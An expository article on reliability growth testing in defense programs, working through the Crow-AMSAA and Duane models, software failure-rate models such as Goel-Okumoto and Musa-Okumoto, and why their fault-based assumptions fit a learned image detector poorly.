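# Reliability growth models and fault-based failure assumptions applied to machine learning

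## Test-analyze-fix programs and the assumptions they make

Reliability growth is the improvement in a system's reliability that comes from testing it, finding out why it failed, correcting the cause and testing again. The US Department of Defense calls this process test-analyze-fix and has used it for decades to develop aircraft, vehicles, radars and missiles. Program managers use statistical models that relate the number of failures to the amount of testing to judge whether a system will be reliable enough by the time the armed forces buy it in quantity.

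A lot of money depends on that judgment. In 2009 Charles McQueary, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gave the example of a Seahawk helicopter for which 2.4 more hours of mean time to failure would have saved $592.3 million over 20 years. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study the Pentagon commissioned from a panel of outside experts, includes the figure.

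### Reliability, failure and fault

Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Senior Leaders Should Emphasize Key Practices to Improve Weapon System Reliability* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives essentially this definition. Both the time and the conditions matter, so a truck with a 90 percent chance of finishing a day on paved roads may have a much smaller chance of finishing a week on sand.

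A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users require of it. A fault is a defect in the design, the code or a part that can cause failures, and that engineers can in principle find and correct. After a failure, engineers look for the fault that caused it. A fault can remain in a system for years without causing a failure if the conditions that would expose it never arise. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, with its own cause and rate. For example, a truck may stop because its coolant leaks or because its alternator burns out. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time per failure, so 20 failures in 2,000 hours give an MTBF of 100 hours.

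Defense testers distinguish reliability from effectiveness. In the National Research Council's summary of the official terms, effectiveness is whether a system can accomplish its missions when everything in it works, and suitability, which includes reliability, is the extent to which everything does work when needed. This distinction is easy to make for a truck but much harder for a component that may be unable to handle some inputs even when every part works as designed.

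### One cycle on a truck part

In an imaginary truck program, four prototypes run for 500 hours each on a test course, 2,000 hours in all, and fail 20 times in total. Five of those times, the driver stops because the engine is overheating. Each time, the test crew files a failure report with the hour meter reading, the terrain, the load, the symptom and what the mechanic found, a coolant line hanging loose from a cracked bracket. The mechanic fits a new bracket of the same design, and the truck goes back to the course. This repair produces no reliability growth, because the new bracket will crack the way the old one did.

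The engineers then analyze the cracks under a microscope. The cracks all start at a sharp inside corner and spread a little with each vibration, which is typical of metal fatigue. The engineers measure the vibration and find that the bracket resonates at the engine speed the trucks use on hills. The fault is the bracket's shape, so they design a thicker bracket with a rounded corner, fit it to all four trucks and run another 2,000 hours on the same course.

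In the retest, one bracket cracks instead of five, and the other failure modes again produce 15 failures. The trucks therefore fail 16 times in 2,000 hours, and the MTBF rises from 100 to 125 hours. The fix removed four-fifths of the bracket's failure rate, so its fix effectiveness factor is 0.8.

The counts alone are weak evidence for that number. If the new bracket were no better than the old one, and six cracks fell at random across two equal test periods, the second period would still have at most one crack about 11 percent of the time. The engineers trust the fix largely because they know where the crack starts, what drives it and why a rounded corner slows it down.

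In the National Research Council's account of the cycle, the retest also serves to check that the change has introduced no new failure modes. A stiffer bracket, for instance, might pass more vibration into the coolant line. According to the same account, the biggest gains tend to come early because failure modes with high rates show up first, and removing one of them helps more than removing a rare one. Some modes stay in the design permanently because correcting them is too expensive or not feasible.

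Real programs do not always check whether their fixes worked. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes the Marine Corps' Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar, whose reliability fell well below its thresholds. A panel of Pentagon experts found that the program's review board decided which failures were valid but never formally assessed whether the corrective actions had worked. The panel also found that earlier tests had defined failure and operating time inconsistently. Without consistent definitions, MTBF figures from different tests are hard to compare meaningfully.

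### The constant failure rate

To get from an MTBF to the chance of finishing a mission, engineers usually assume that the failure rate is constant while the design stays the same. Divide a mission of length t into many short intervals of length d. If the system is equally likely to fail in each of them, the chance of failure in any one is about d/MTBF, and the chance of getting through all t/d of them is (1 − d/MTBF) multiplied by itself t/d times. As the intervals shrink, this product approaches

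R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where R(t) is the reliability over time t. For the imaginary truck, the new bracket raises the chance of a failure-free 24-hour mission from 79 to 83 percent.

Setting t equal to the MTBF gives exp(−1), so a system has only about a 37 percent chance of running for its own MTBF without failing. This surprises people who read an MTBF as a guaranteed life, and it seems to have surprised the Air Force. According to DOT&E, the Air Force wanted a new long-range radar to run continuously for 30 days without a critical failure, and had required a mean of 720 hours (30 days) between such failures. DOT&E pointed out that a radar meeting this requirement would complete the 30 days about 37 percent of the time, and that a 90 percent chance would require a mean of more than 6,800 hours. The Air Force reviewed its needs and settled on 495 hours by the end of government developmental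 testing. By the same formula, a radar with that mean has a 23 percent chance of running for 30 days without a critical failure. The Air Force kept its separate target for availability, the share of time the radar is ready to operate, which depends on repair times as well as failures.

A constant failure rate means that a system is no more likely to fail in the next hour after 500 hours of use than it was in its first hour. This is usually false for a single part. Metal fatigues, bearings wear and seals corrode, so an old part is more likely to fail than a new one. But a whole truck contains thousands of parts of different ages, and replacing one doesn't make the others any newer. When many independent streams of failures are combined, and each contributes only a little to the total, failures occur almost as if at random at a steady rate. This result is called the Palm–Khintchine theorem.

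Other failures have little to do with age, such as when a rock strikes the radiator or a voltage surge burns out a circuit board. If such shocks come at a steady average rate, so do the failures. A steady rate is a reasonable approximation over the middle of a vehicle's life, and operating hours are a sensible measure of exposure then, because every hour adds vibration, heat and another chance of a shock. The approximation breaks down early in life, when manufacturing defects surface, and later, when the whole fleet starts to wear out. It also breaks down when parts share a cause of failure, such as one bad batch of steel.

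### What growth models are for

Developmental testing can last for years. It often starts with components and subsystems, and it mostly follows a script. Operational testing comes later and lasts perhaps a few months. In these later tests, typical troops use and maintain the whole system in conditions as realistic as safety and the test range allow.

Growth models such as Crow-AMSAA, in which expected cumulative failures follow a power law of test time, are used to plan, track and project reliability growth across these tests. The National Research Council judges each use differently.

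Planners use the models to estimate how many hours of testing a program needs to get from its likely initial reliability to the required level. The panel reproduces one planning curve with a target MTBF of 90 hours at the end of developmental testing, an expected MTBF of 81 hours in the operational test, and a requirement of 65 hours. The 10 percent drop allows for failure modes that appear only in realistic use. The panel considers this use of the models reasonable if the assumed growth rate is plausible for the kind of system.

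Tracking combines the results of successive tests into an estimate of current reliability. The panel accepts this use where analysts have checked the model's assumptions, but it suspects that in many cases the model is just a curve fitted to points, and doubts that it then does better than ordinary regression. Projecting extends the curve beyond the data to predict when the system will meet its reliability requirement or how reliable it will be on a given date. The panel does not support this use without comprehensive validation, which it expects would regularly show that the models fail to predict beyond the very near future. These judgments concern conventional defense systems without learned components.

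### The record of defense systems

Between 2006 and 2011, DOT&E reported to Congress on 52 major defense systems. Half failed to meet their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went on to full-rate production, according to the National Research Council. Pentagon estimates in the same study put the share of operational tests of the largest programs that met reliability requirements at 41 percent in 1985–1990 and 20 percent in 1996–2000.

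More documentation of reliability growth plans did not obviously improve reliability. When DOT&E surveyed 90 programs for its 2014 report, 89 percent had a reliability growth strategy and 83 percent had put growth curves into their test plans. Yet only 44 percent met their reliability thresholds in initial operational testing, and 57 percent in follow-on tests after fielding.

The newest figures are for suitability as a whole, so they are not directly comparable. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 3 of 13 systems as operationally suitable in fiscal year 2025, against 77 of 159 over the previous nine years. The sample for 2025 is small, and the other 10 systems had shortfalls that included safety and training as well as hardware and software reliability. The 2022 results show reliability more clearly. DOT&E judged 6 of 13 systems unsuitable that year, and all 6 had poor reliability,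 from a mix of software and hardware failures.

These shortfalls don't prove that the growth models are wrong, since the National Research Council traces them mainly to systems that were already unreliable when developmental testing began. It contrasts the Pentagon's reliance on testing with the commercial practice of designing for reliability from the start. GAO found that the seven programs it examined often put schedule and cost ahead of reliability engineering. Still, the record shows that a growth curve in a test plan is poor evidence that the growth will happen, even for machines whose failures engineers understand well.

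### A detector that learns from photographs

A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data. For example, a small reconnaissance drone might find vehicles on the ground by passing each camera picture to a neural network, a program that puts the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network draws boxes on the picture and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its contents match the category "vehicle". The drone reports every box that scores above a threshold, say 0.5, to its operator.

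The arithmetic depends on millions of numbers called weights, and no engineer chooses them. The developers collect perhaps 50,000 aerial photographs, and people draw a box around every vehicle in them. Training starts with random weights. A computer runs the network on a batch of photographs, compares the network's boxes with the human ones and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss L. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight w, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

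new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of rounds the boxes mostly agree with the human ones. The finished detector contains no written rule for what a truck looks like, and the same code trained on different photographs would give a different detector.

Suppose that most of the training photographs come from a desert range in summer. The detector finds 95 of every 100 trucks over desert, but only 60 over a snowy forest, which is unlike its training data. The camera works, the code runs as written and the weights are exactly those that training produced. The 40 missed trucks are still failures by the definition above, because the drone's users needed to know about them. DOT&E had this kind of situation in mind when its 2022 review called for continued monitoring of AI-based systems after fielding, as they encounter environments absent from their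 training and testing.

The drone has no obvious counterpart to the sharp corner of the bracket. It could be the missing photographs of snow, the threshold, or the weights taken together. The natural remedy is to add snow scenes and retrain, but that can change every weight in the network, including those used to detect trucks in the desert.

### Four assumptions

Test-analyze-fix, and the models that go with it, depend on the following assumptions.

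- Failures can be recognized. An overheated engine stops the truck and the driver reports it. A truck that the detector misses leaves nothing on the operator's screen, so a tester can count the failure only by knowing from some other source that the truck was there.
- Failures come from discrete faults. The bracket had one defect that engineers could isolate and describe. Growth models of the kind that track individual failure modes go further, and assume that each mode acts independently and causes failures at its own rate.
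- Fixes remove faults without adding others. The National Research Council attaches this condition to the step-by-step growth that such models describe.
- Test conditions resemble use, and stay alike from one test to the next. Growth models generally assume that only the design changes between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and improve in the cold and then test in the heat: its measured reliability may fall although it has fewer failure modes than before. For the drone, the conditions that matter include everything that might appear in front of its camera.

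## How the Crow-AMSAA model turns failure times into a growth curve

The Crow-AMSAA model describes how failures accumulate while engineers test a system and correct the faults they find. Analysts fit it to the failure times to get a curve of mean time between failures (MTBF) against test time. The end of the curve estimates the MTBF of the design as it stands when testing stops. The model grew out of a pattern in General Electric's failure data, and the Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) later popularized a statistical version.

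### Duane's straight line

J. T. Duane of General Electric had failure data for five types of machine, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each type, he divided the total failures to date by the total test hours. He plotted this cumulative failure rate against the hours on log-log paper, where 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. The points for each type lay close to a straight line sloping downward. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) reported that quite different systems improved at very similar rates, and proposed using the line to monitor a program and predict its reliability growth.

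If N(t) is the number of failures by test time t, the straight line means that

N(t)/t = k·t^(−α)

where k sets the height of the line and α its steepness. With α = 0.5, testing for four times as long halves the cumulative failure rate. Multiplying both sides by t gives N(t) = k·t^(1−α), which is a power law.

*Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British manual on the reliability of defence systems, gives 0.1 to 0.6 as the typical range for α. Programs at the low end give reliability little thought during development and correct faults as they come across them. Programs at the high end test vigorously, fix faults quickly and have their managers' active support. So α depends on how an organization works as well as what it is building, and its value can't be predicted from a physical law.

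### Crow's probability model

Duane's line doesn't account for chance. Two identical programs would have failures at different times, and the line doesn't show how much their estimates might differ. In 1974 Larry Crow, then at AMSAA, accounted for this variation by treating the failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process.

A Poisson process describes events that happen at random times. If we divide a test into very short intervals, each interval has a small chance of containing one failure and practically no chance of containing two, and failures in other intervals do not affect that chance. The process is homogeneous if the chance is the same in every interval, as it is for a truck with a constant failure rate, and nonhomogeneous if the chance changes during the test.

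In Crow's model, the expected number of failures by cumulative test time t is

E[N(t)] = λt^β

where λ sets the scale and β, which equals 1 − α, sets the shape. The slope of this curve at time t is the failure intensity,

ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1)

or the expected number of failures per hour at that point in the test. Its reciprocal, 1/ρ(t), is the instantaneous MTBF. This is the MTBF the system would have from then on if the engineers stopped changing it.

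When β is below 1, the failure intensity falls as testing continues, so reliability is growing. When β equals 1, the intensity stays constant at λ. When β is above 1, the intensity rises, so reliability is declining.

The number of failures between hours a and b has a mean of m = λ(b^β − a^β), and the probability of exactly k failures in that interval is m^k·e^(−m)/k!. Analysts can use these probabilities to put a margin of error on an MTBF and to test whether the curve fits the data, neither of which they could do with Duane's line.

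If several prototypes are on test, t is the sum of their hours. It can also measure exposure in other units, such as test cycles or missile firings. The model is still in everyday use, and JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a manual page for a commercial statistics package, gives the same intensity formula.

### Ten failures in 1,000 hours

Suppose engineers test an aircraft generator for 1,000 hours and fix the cause of each failure before they resume. The generator fails ten times.

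| Failure | Hour, t | ln(1,000/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 45 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 90 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 240 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 360 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 520 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 710 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 930 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 20.13 |

To fit the model, analysts look for the values of λ and β that make these failure times most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. For n failures at times t_1 to t_n in a test that stops at a fixed time T, the logarithm of that probability is

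n·ln λ + n·ln β + (β − 1)·Σ ln t_i − λT^β

At its highest point, the slope of this expression is zero with respect to both λ and β. The slope for λ gives n/λ = T^β. The slope for β gives n/β + Σ ln t_i = λT^β·ln T, and the right-hand side is n·ln T because λT^β equals n. The two estimates are therefore

β = n / Σ ln(T/t_i) and λ = n / T^β

For the generator, β is 10/20.13, or about 0.50, and λ is about 0.32. Substituting the estimate of λ into the intensity formula gives ρ(T) = β·n/T, which is about 0.005 failures per hour. The current MTBF is the reciprocal, about 201 hours, compared with a plain average of 100 hours (1,000 hours divided by ten failures).

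The earlier a failure occurs, the larger ln(T/t) is, and β is the reciprocal of the average of these logarithms. If a failure were equally likely at any hour of the test, ln(T/t) would average 1 over many such tests, and β would be near 1. The generator's failures bunch near the start, so its average is 2.01 and β is about 0.5.

The plain average is lower because it is calculated over all 1,000 hours, as if the generator's design had never changed. Four of the failures came in the first 100 hours, from versions of the generator that no longer exist, and only three came in the last 500. With β close to 0.5, expected failures grow roughly as the square root of test time, and the slope of a square-root curve at any point is half its average slope up to that point. At the end of the test, the generator therefore fails at about half its average rate, so its MTBF is about twice the plain average.

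A simpler correction is to count only the last 500 hours, which gives an MTBF of 167 hours. The model's estimate is higher because it accounts for the MTBF rising during that period, from 142 hours at the start to 201 at the end.

Early failures raise the formula's estimate of current MTBF because they make the improvement look steeper. Without the failure at hour 5, the generator would have a better record, but the estimate would fall from 201 to 183 hours. An eleventh failure at hour 1 would raise it to 223 hours. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for program offices and contractors, counts it as a benefit that analysts can keep all the failure data instead of purging old failures. Keeping them is fair if the engineers found and removed the cause of each one. But if the failure at hour 1 was really a mistake by a test crew still learning its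 job, it would raise the estimate without any corresponding improvement in the design.

### How much ten failures can settle

The estimate of 201 hours is very uncertain. *Reliability Growth Models* includes a table of factors for converting an estimate into a confidence interval, based on the number of failures. For ten failures in a test of fixed length, the factors for 90 percent confidence are 0.476 and 2.575, so the generator's interval is 96 to 518 hours. The generator has a 78 percent chance of running for 24 hours without failing if the true value is at the lower end, and a 95 percent chance if it is at the upper end.

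The data show convincingly that the generator became more reliable, although they leave open whether its current MTBF is 100 hours or 500. If its failure rate had been constant throughout, the logarithms would add up to 20.13 or more in only about 0.5 percent of tests with ten failures.

The interval is this wide partly because the model also has to estimate a trend. An analyst who assumed a constant failure rate would get a 90 percent interval of 59 to 184 hours from the same ten failures. That interval is proportionally much narrower, but it estimates the wrong quantity if the design kept changing.

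More failures would narrow the interval. With 30 failures, the 90 percent interval runs from 35 percent below the estimate to 63 percent above it, and with 100, it runs from 21 percent below to 29 percent above. But as a system becomes more reliable, testers wait longer for each failure, and an expensive system with a high MTBF may not fail 30 times in the test time a program has.

### Assumptions behind the curve

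These intervals are valid only if the failures follow the power-law process, which requires independent failure counts, constant test conditions, improvement only through design changes, and smooth growth.

The Crow-AMSAA model assumes that failure counts are independent, so the number of failures in one stretch of the test doesn't affect the number in another. This fits badly with test-analyze-fix, because failures prompt the fixes. If several serious faults show up in the first week, engineers can remove them early and the next month may be unusually quiet, but if the same faults stay hidden that week, they remain in the design. The National Research Council recognizes that the pattern of growth is random because it depends on which failure modes happen to occur. In Crow's model, however, the failure intensity follows a fixed curve that depends only on test time, regardless of what the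 testers have found.

The model assumes that test conditions stay the same and that reliability improves only through design changes. Moving from cold to hot testing can therefore hide growth. If fixes raise a system's mean time between failures (MTBF) in the cold from 50 to 100 hours, but other faults then stop it every 25 hours in the heat, the measured MTBF falls to 25 hours.

The model can also show growth that didn't happen. If testers had run the generator hard for the first 100 hours and gently after that, a design that never changed could have produced the same ten failure times. The formulas would still give an MTBF of 201 hours. The Department of Defense's handbook also warns about "non-tactical" fixes, meaning changes that will not be in the version troops receive. These fixes inflate both the growth rate and the estimated reliability.

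The National Research Council notes that one could draw a separate growth curve for each environment, though it calls the idea somewhat extreme. It also describes Crow's 2008 method for keeping the mix of conditions consistent. Testers choose checkpoints in advance, such as certain mileages, where they compare the mix of use so far with the intended mix and adjust the remaining tests.

Reliability improves in steps, because a design stays the same until someone changes it. The handbook's derivation starts with a constant failure rate between modifications, then approximates the steps with a smooth curve. This approximation is reasonable when engineers make many small fixes throughout the test, but poor when they save up their fixes and install them together.

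For example, suppose that a prototype fails ten times in 500 hours, once every 50 hours. Engineers then install a block of fixes, and the prototype fails only twice in the next 500 hours. Its MTBF since the fixes is 250 hours, but if the failures are evenly spaced within each half, the Crow-AMSAA formulas give an MTBF of only 119 hours at the end of the test. *Reliability Growth Models* recommends fitting separate curves before and after such a jump and using only the later one to estimate current reliability.

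If engineers delay every fix until the test ends, the curve shows no growth. The handbook therefore recommends tracking models for programs that install fixes during a test. To predict the benefit of delayed fixes, analysts use other models that treat failure modes individually and use an estimate of how well each fix will work.

### Checking the fit

Analysts usually use the Cramér–von Mises statistic to test whether failure times follow a power law. It adds up the squared gaps between the fitted curve and the actual sequence of failures, so a large value is evidence against the model. With ten failures, analysts would reject the model at the 5 percent significance level if the statistic exceeded 0.212. The generator's statistic is about 0.013, but its failure times are made up, which is why they fit the curve unusually well.

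The prototype with the block of fixes scores about 0.096, also well below its cutoff of 0.214. So with 12 failures, the test does not detect a sudden fivefold drop in the failure rate, even though the fitted MTBF is off by half. Passing the test is weak evidence for the model when there are few failures.

A good fit also cannot show why the failures became rarer. The statistic uses only the failure times, so the same times give the same result whether engineers removed faults, the crew learned to avoid them or the weather improved. The steps the Department of Defense suggests before fitting a model include grouping failures by system configuration, checking for differences in test conditions and plotting the failures to look for a trend.

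*Reliability Growth Models* cautions that a log-log plot is insensitive to changes late in a program. A new failure adds little to a cumulative total already in the dozens, and the logarithmic scale squeezes the latest hours into a small part of the page. The manual recommends also using a second method, such as a moving average, that shows recent changes more clearly.

### Choosing how long to test

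The National Research Council's two main concerns about growth models are that time on test often predicts reliability poorly and that the models generally fail to represent test conditions. An hour of testing reveals a fault only if something in that hour triggers it. Failures depend on temperature, load, terrain and many other conditions, so a single reliability figure plotted against test hours is sometimes an incomplete summary.

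The panel still accepts growth models for planning, because so little is known about a system before development that no planning method is clearly better than another. To keep the assumed growth rate realistic, it suggests choosing β from records of similarly structured systems, preferably ones that have nearly identical components and have already been through developmental and operational testing. The panel could not determine whether programs commonly do this.

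Small differences in the growth rate α greatly change the testing time required. *Reliability Growth Models* gives the example of a system with an MTBF of 60 hours after its first 100 hours of testing and a target of 600 hours. The system needs about 9,000 hours of testing if α = 0.40 and about 7,600 if α = 0.41. By the same formulas, it would need 2,500 hours if α = 0.50 and about 66,000 if α = 0.30. All of these values of α are within the typical range, so a planner who has no record of similar systems could justify any figure from 2,500 to 66,000 hours.

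In *Analysis of the Reliability Disparity and Reliability Growth Analysis*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Er (2005) found the same problem when planning tests of a combat system. The required test time was sensitive to the growth rate, the initial reliability and the length of the first test. Er noted that in practice the schedule and budget usually fix the total test time. A planner may then work backward from the available hours to the growth rate that would make them sufficient, so it is especially important to check whether any similar program has achieved that rate.

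### Tracking reliability across tests

A growth model is useful for estimating current reliability because it uses all the data. The last test before a decision may be short and produce only a few failures. Combining it with earlier tests can narrow the margin of error and reduce the effect of chance.

The National Research Council's condition that analysts first check the model's assumptions is hardest to meet between one test and the next. Early tests often take place in a laboratory, and later ones in the field under greater stress. Engineers may also add functions between tests, and a new software module can bring in more failures than the latest fixes removed. The Department of Defense designed its tracking model for use within a single test phase. Er followed this approach and analyzed each of three phases separately for the combat system's two main subsystems. Both started with low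 reliability and improved, and by the end Er estimated that the system met its predicted reliability. That estimate depended partly on assumptions about how well fixes made after testing would work, and Er warned that only more testing could show whether those assumptions were right.

*Summary of Findings and Recommendations From the National Research Council Report*, by Fries, Cherry and colleagues, recommends that when a model's assumptions may not hold, analysts check how much the results change under alternative models before an important decision. The National Research Council panel also wants analysts to look beyond failure times to the failure modes, differences between individual prototypes, and the observations of engineers and operators. Even close agreement with the planned curve doesn't establish that a system is reliable enough, because the tests may have been easier than real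 use.

### Forecasting beyond the data

The panel objects most strongly to forecasting without comprehensive validation, because extrapolation is a harder test of a model than fitting existing data. Fries and colleagues repeat the warning against forecasting far ahead when a model's assumptions are in question, but make an exception for early planning that uses relevant historical data.

The British manual takes nearly the opposite view. It says that any growth model is mainly valuable for forecasting the MTBF a planned program can achieve and then monitoring progress toward it. It defends Duane's model on the grounds that development data from many kinds of equipment have fitted the line well. The formula gives an infinite failure rate at time zero and lets growth continue forever, but the manual argues that neither flaw matters much over the range of a normal development program.

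The panel has the better argument, at least for the time after the last data point. A curve that fits well can still give an imprecise forecast. The generator's fitted curve puts the doubling of its MTBF at about 4,000 hours of total test time, but the 90 percent confidence interval for β runs from 0.27 to 0.78, which corresponds to a total of anywhere from about 2,600 to 23,000 hours. This range assumes that the power law is exactly right and that engineers keep up the same effort under the same conditions. *A General Framework for Learning Curve Reliability Growth Models* reports a related difficulty for a broad family of growth models. In its numerical trials, a system's ultimate performance was hard to estimate from early failures, and maximum likelihood estimates were unstable when the tests were short and covered few systems.

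A real program may also stop improving. The National Research Council describes systems whose estimated reliability stalls well below the target after a few tests while new failure modes keep appearing. Under the power law, MTBF keeps rising for any β below 1, so a forecast from the early data would miss the stall.

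## How software came to be given a failure rate

The trucks and generators in the earlier examples fail at unpredictable times because metal fatigues, parts differ and shocks arrive without warning. None of this happens to a computer program. The National Research Council points out that a program given the same inputs produces the same result every time, whereas a machine can fail at a different moment and from a different cause each time engineers repeat a test. Some software experts used to argue that a failure rate for software was meaningless, because a program handles a given input either correctly every time or incorrectly every time.

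Defense programs put software failures on reliability growth curves. The justification is a theory that Bev Littlewood of City University in London, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and other researchers developed from the 1970s onward. It explains how a component that behaves in a completely repeatable way can still fail at random.

### Failing regions

Suppose that the reconnaissance drone has a conventional navigation program as well as its learned detector. The program takes the drone's position, the next waypoint and the wind, and calculates a heading for that leg of the flight. Each combination of these numbers is one input, and all the possible combinations make up the input space. The code has three faults:

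- It divides by the difference in longitude, so it stops when the next waypoint is due north or south.
- It takes the square root of a negative number when the crosswind is faster than the drone's airspeed. It should report that the drone can't fly the leg, but it stops instead.
- It ignores the jump from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west, so it sends the drone the long way around the world when a leg crosses that line.

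Each fault makes the program fail on a set of inputs, called the fault's failing region. The program always fails on inputs inside these regions and never on inputs outside them. But nobody knows in advance where the regions are or which inputs future missions will require. The National Research Council also treats the code's response to an operation as fixed and the rate at which users request each type of operation as random.

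For this argument, an input has to include whatever the program has stored in memory. A program that slowly fills its memory may stop after a week of running. This looks like wear, but the program will stop again whenever it reaches the same state, and restarting it fully restores it.

### The operational profile

To get from failing regions to a failure rate, engineers need to know how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) called this the operational profile and defined it as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. In slides from a later course, Musa (1999) gave part of a profile for a telephone service, in which 18 percent of operations are answered voice calls to customers without a pager, 17 percent are unanswered calls to such customers, and 15 percent are fax calls. Musa wanted developers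 to divide their effort among functions according to how much each is used.

If P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, the probability that the program fails on its next run is

p = Σ P(x), summed over every x in a failing region

or simply the share of use that falls in failing regions. The table works this out for the navigation program over a home training range and over the central Pacific. The drone flies ten legs an hour, and no leg falls in two regions at once.

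| Failing region | Share of legs, home range | Share of legs, central Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint due north or south | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Crosswind faster than airspeed | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| Leg crosses 180 degrees | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Failure probability per leg, p | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| Mean time between failures | 40 hours | 4 hours |

The same code has a mean time between failures of 40 hours on the home range and 4 hours over the Pacific. Correcting the due-north fault would raise the home figure to 200 hours but the Pacific figure only to 4.3 hours. Correcting the 180-degree fault would not change the home figure. The National Research Council lists this dependence on use as one reason it is difficult to build a software reliability model that depends only on time.

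If each leg is an independent draw from the profile, the chance of completing n legs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. At r legs per hour, the reliability over t hours is therefore

R(t) = exp(−rpt)

This is the formula for a constant failure rate, with an MTBF of 1/(rp). Over the home range, an eight-hour flight of 80 six-minute legs has an 82 percent chance of finishing without a navigation failure. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013), a survey of such models, gives the exact failure rate per unit of time as −ln(1 − p)/Δt, where Δt is the length of one run. For the home range, the exact rate differs from the approximate rate, rp, by about 0.1 percent.

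Independence is a strong assumption, because inputs often come in runs. A drone that patrols back and forth across the 180-degree line will fail on one crossing after another, while a drone that stays on one side will never fail that way. Most flights would then have no failures and a few would have many, so the exponential formula would give the wrong chance of completing a flight, even with the correct average number of failures per hour.

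### Estimating the rate from tests

Testers can estimate p without finding the failing regions. They draw inputs at random from the profile, run the program and count the share of runs that fail. In practice, they often prefer to test unusual conditions more heavily, and a simple count then overstates or understates the failure probability in use. The Nelson model corrects for this. Testers divide the inputs into groups, measure the share of failures in each and weight it by how often the group occurs in use:

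p = Σ (n_i/N_i)·p_i

where group i makes up a share p_i of actual use and fails in n_i of N_i test runs.

Suppose 70 percent of a drone's flight legs are short, 25 percent are long and 5 percent are near the poles. Testers run 200 legs of each kind and see 0, 1 and 10 failures, respectively. The unweighted failure rate is 11 in 600, or about 1.8 percent. Weighting each kind by its share of flight legs brings the estimate under 0.4 percent, because most of the failures were on legs near the poles, which are rare.

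The estimate of zero for short legs may be too low. If one short leg in 200 actually fails, 200 runs would still miss the problem about 37 percent of the time, and the true overall failure probability would be almost twice the estimate. The National Research Council notes that the simplest version of this model gives a reliability of 100 percent whenever a test finds no failures.

Records from the field can also provide an estimate, but *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on software assurance, requires that the software stay exactly the same and that the environment and mix of inputs match those of the intended use. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of the British manual on the reliability of defence systems, is somewhat more permissive. It accepts operating history if customers have used the product in a range of applications that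 cover the most typical inputs, but it warns that people who report failures by hand miss some and misdiagnose others.

### Two models of debugging

A growth model also has to describe what happens when engineers correct the program. Suppose they remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault whose region has a share w of use causes failures at a rate of r·w per hour, so the chance that testers have found it by hour t is 1 − e^(−rwt). Adding these chances for all the faults gives the expected number of failures by that time. How this number grows therefore depends on how many faults there are and how much their shares of use vary.

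Goel and Okumoto's model, from 1979, is the simplest case. The program starts with a finite expected number of faults, a, and testers find each one at the same rate, b. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

and the failure intensity is ρ(t) = b·(a − m(t)), or b times the expected number of faults still in the code. Debugging is perfect, so each failure leads to the removal of one fault, engineers add no new ones, and every fix lowers the intensity by the same amount. The curve of cumulative failures levels off at a.

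Musa and Okumoto's model, from 1984, allows for unequal faults, so early fixes help more than later ones, as they do with hardware. The intensity falls by a constant proportion with each expected failure:

ρ(t) = ρ₀·e^(−θ·m(t))

where ρ₀ is the initial intensity and θ sets how much each failure and its fix reduce it. Solving for m(t) gives

m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(ρ₀θt + 1)

The logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the program never runs out of faults. Even so, debugging always helps on average. Late in testing, the MTBF rises roughly in proportion to test time, whereas in the Crow-AMSAA model with β = 0.5 it rises with the square root of test time.

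The choice between the two models strongly affects forecasts. Suppose a program initially fails once every two hours and testers see about 32 failures in the first 100 hours. Both models can match these numbers, with a = 50 and b = 0.01 per hour in the first model and θ = 0.0271 in the second.

| Test hours | Goel-Okumoto: expected failures | Goel-Okumoto: MTBF (hours) | Musa-Okumoto: expected failures | Musa-Okumoto: MTBF (hours) |
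|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.6 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 48.4 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 49.7 | 297 | 75.7 | 15.6 |

By hour 500, the forecasts of mean time between failures differ by a factor of 19. The first 100 hours of data can't show which is right, because at hour 50 the curves differ by less than one failure, and chance alone would typically move the count by four or five.

The National Research Council concludes that reliability growth models are of limited use at best for predicting software reliability, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability can fall as well as rise during development. It adds that developers often work until the software passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a curve to. *Software Metrics*, a textbook that includes material by Littlewood, does not recommend any single growth technique without reservation.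 Some models do allow for bad fixes. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* describes one in which reliability changes only when developers upgrade the program, and an upgrade can lower it.

The panel prefers predictions based on measurements of the code and its history, such as how many lines developers have recently changed, how complex the code is and how much its parts depend on one another. Researchers have found statistical links between such measurements and later failures in several large software projects.

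### How defense programs treat software

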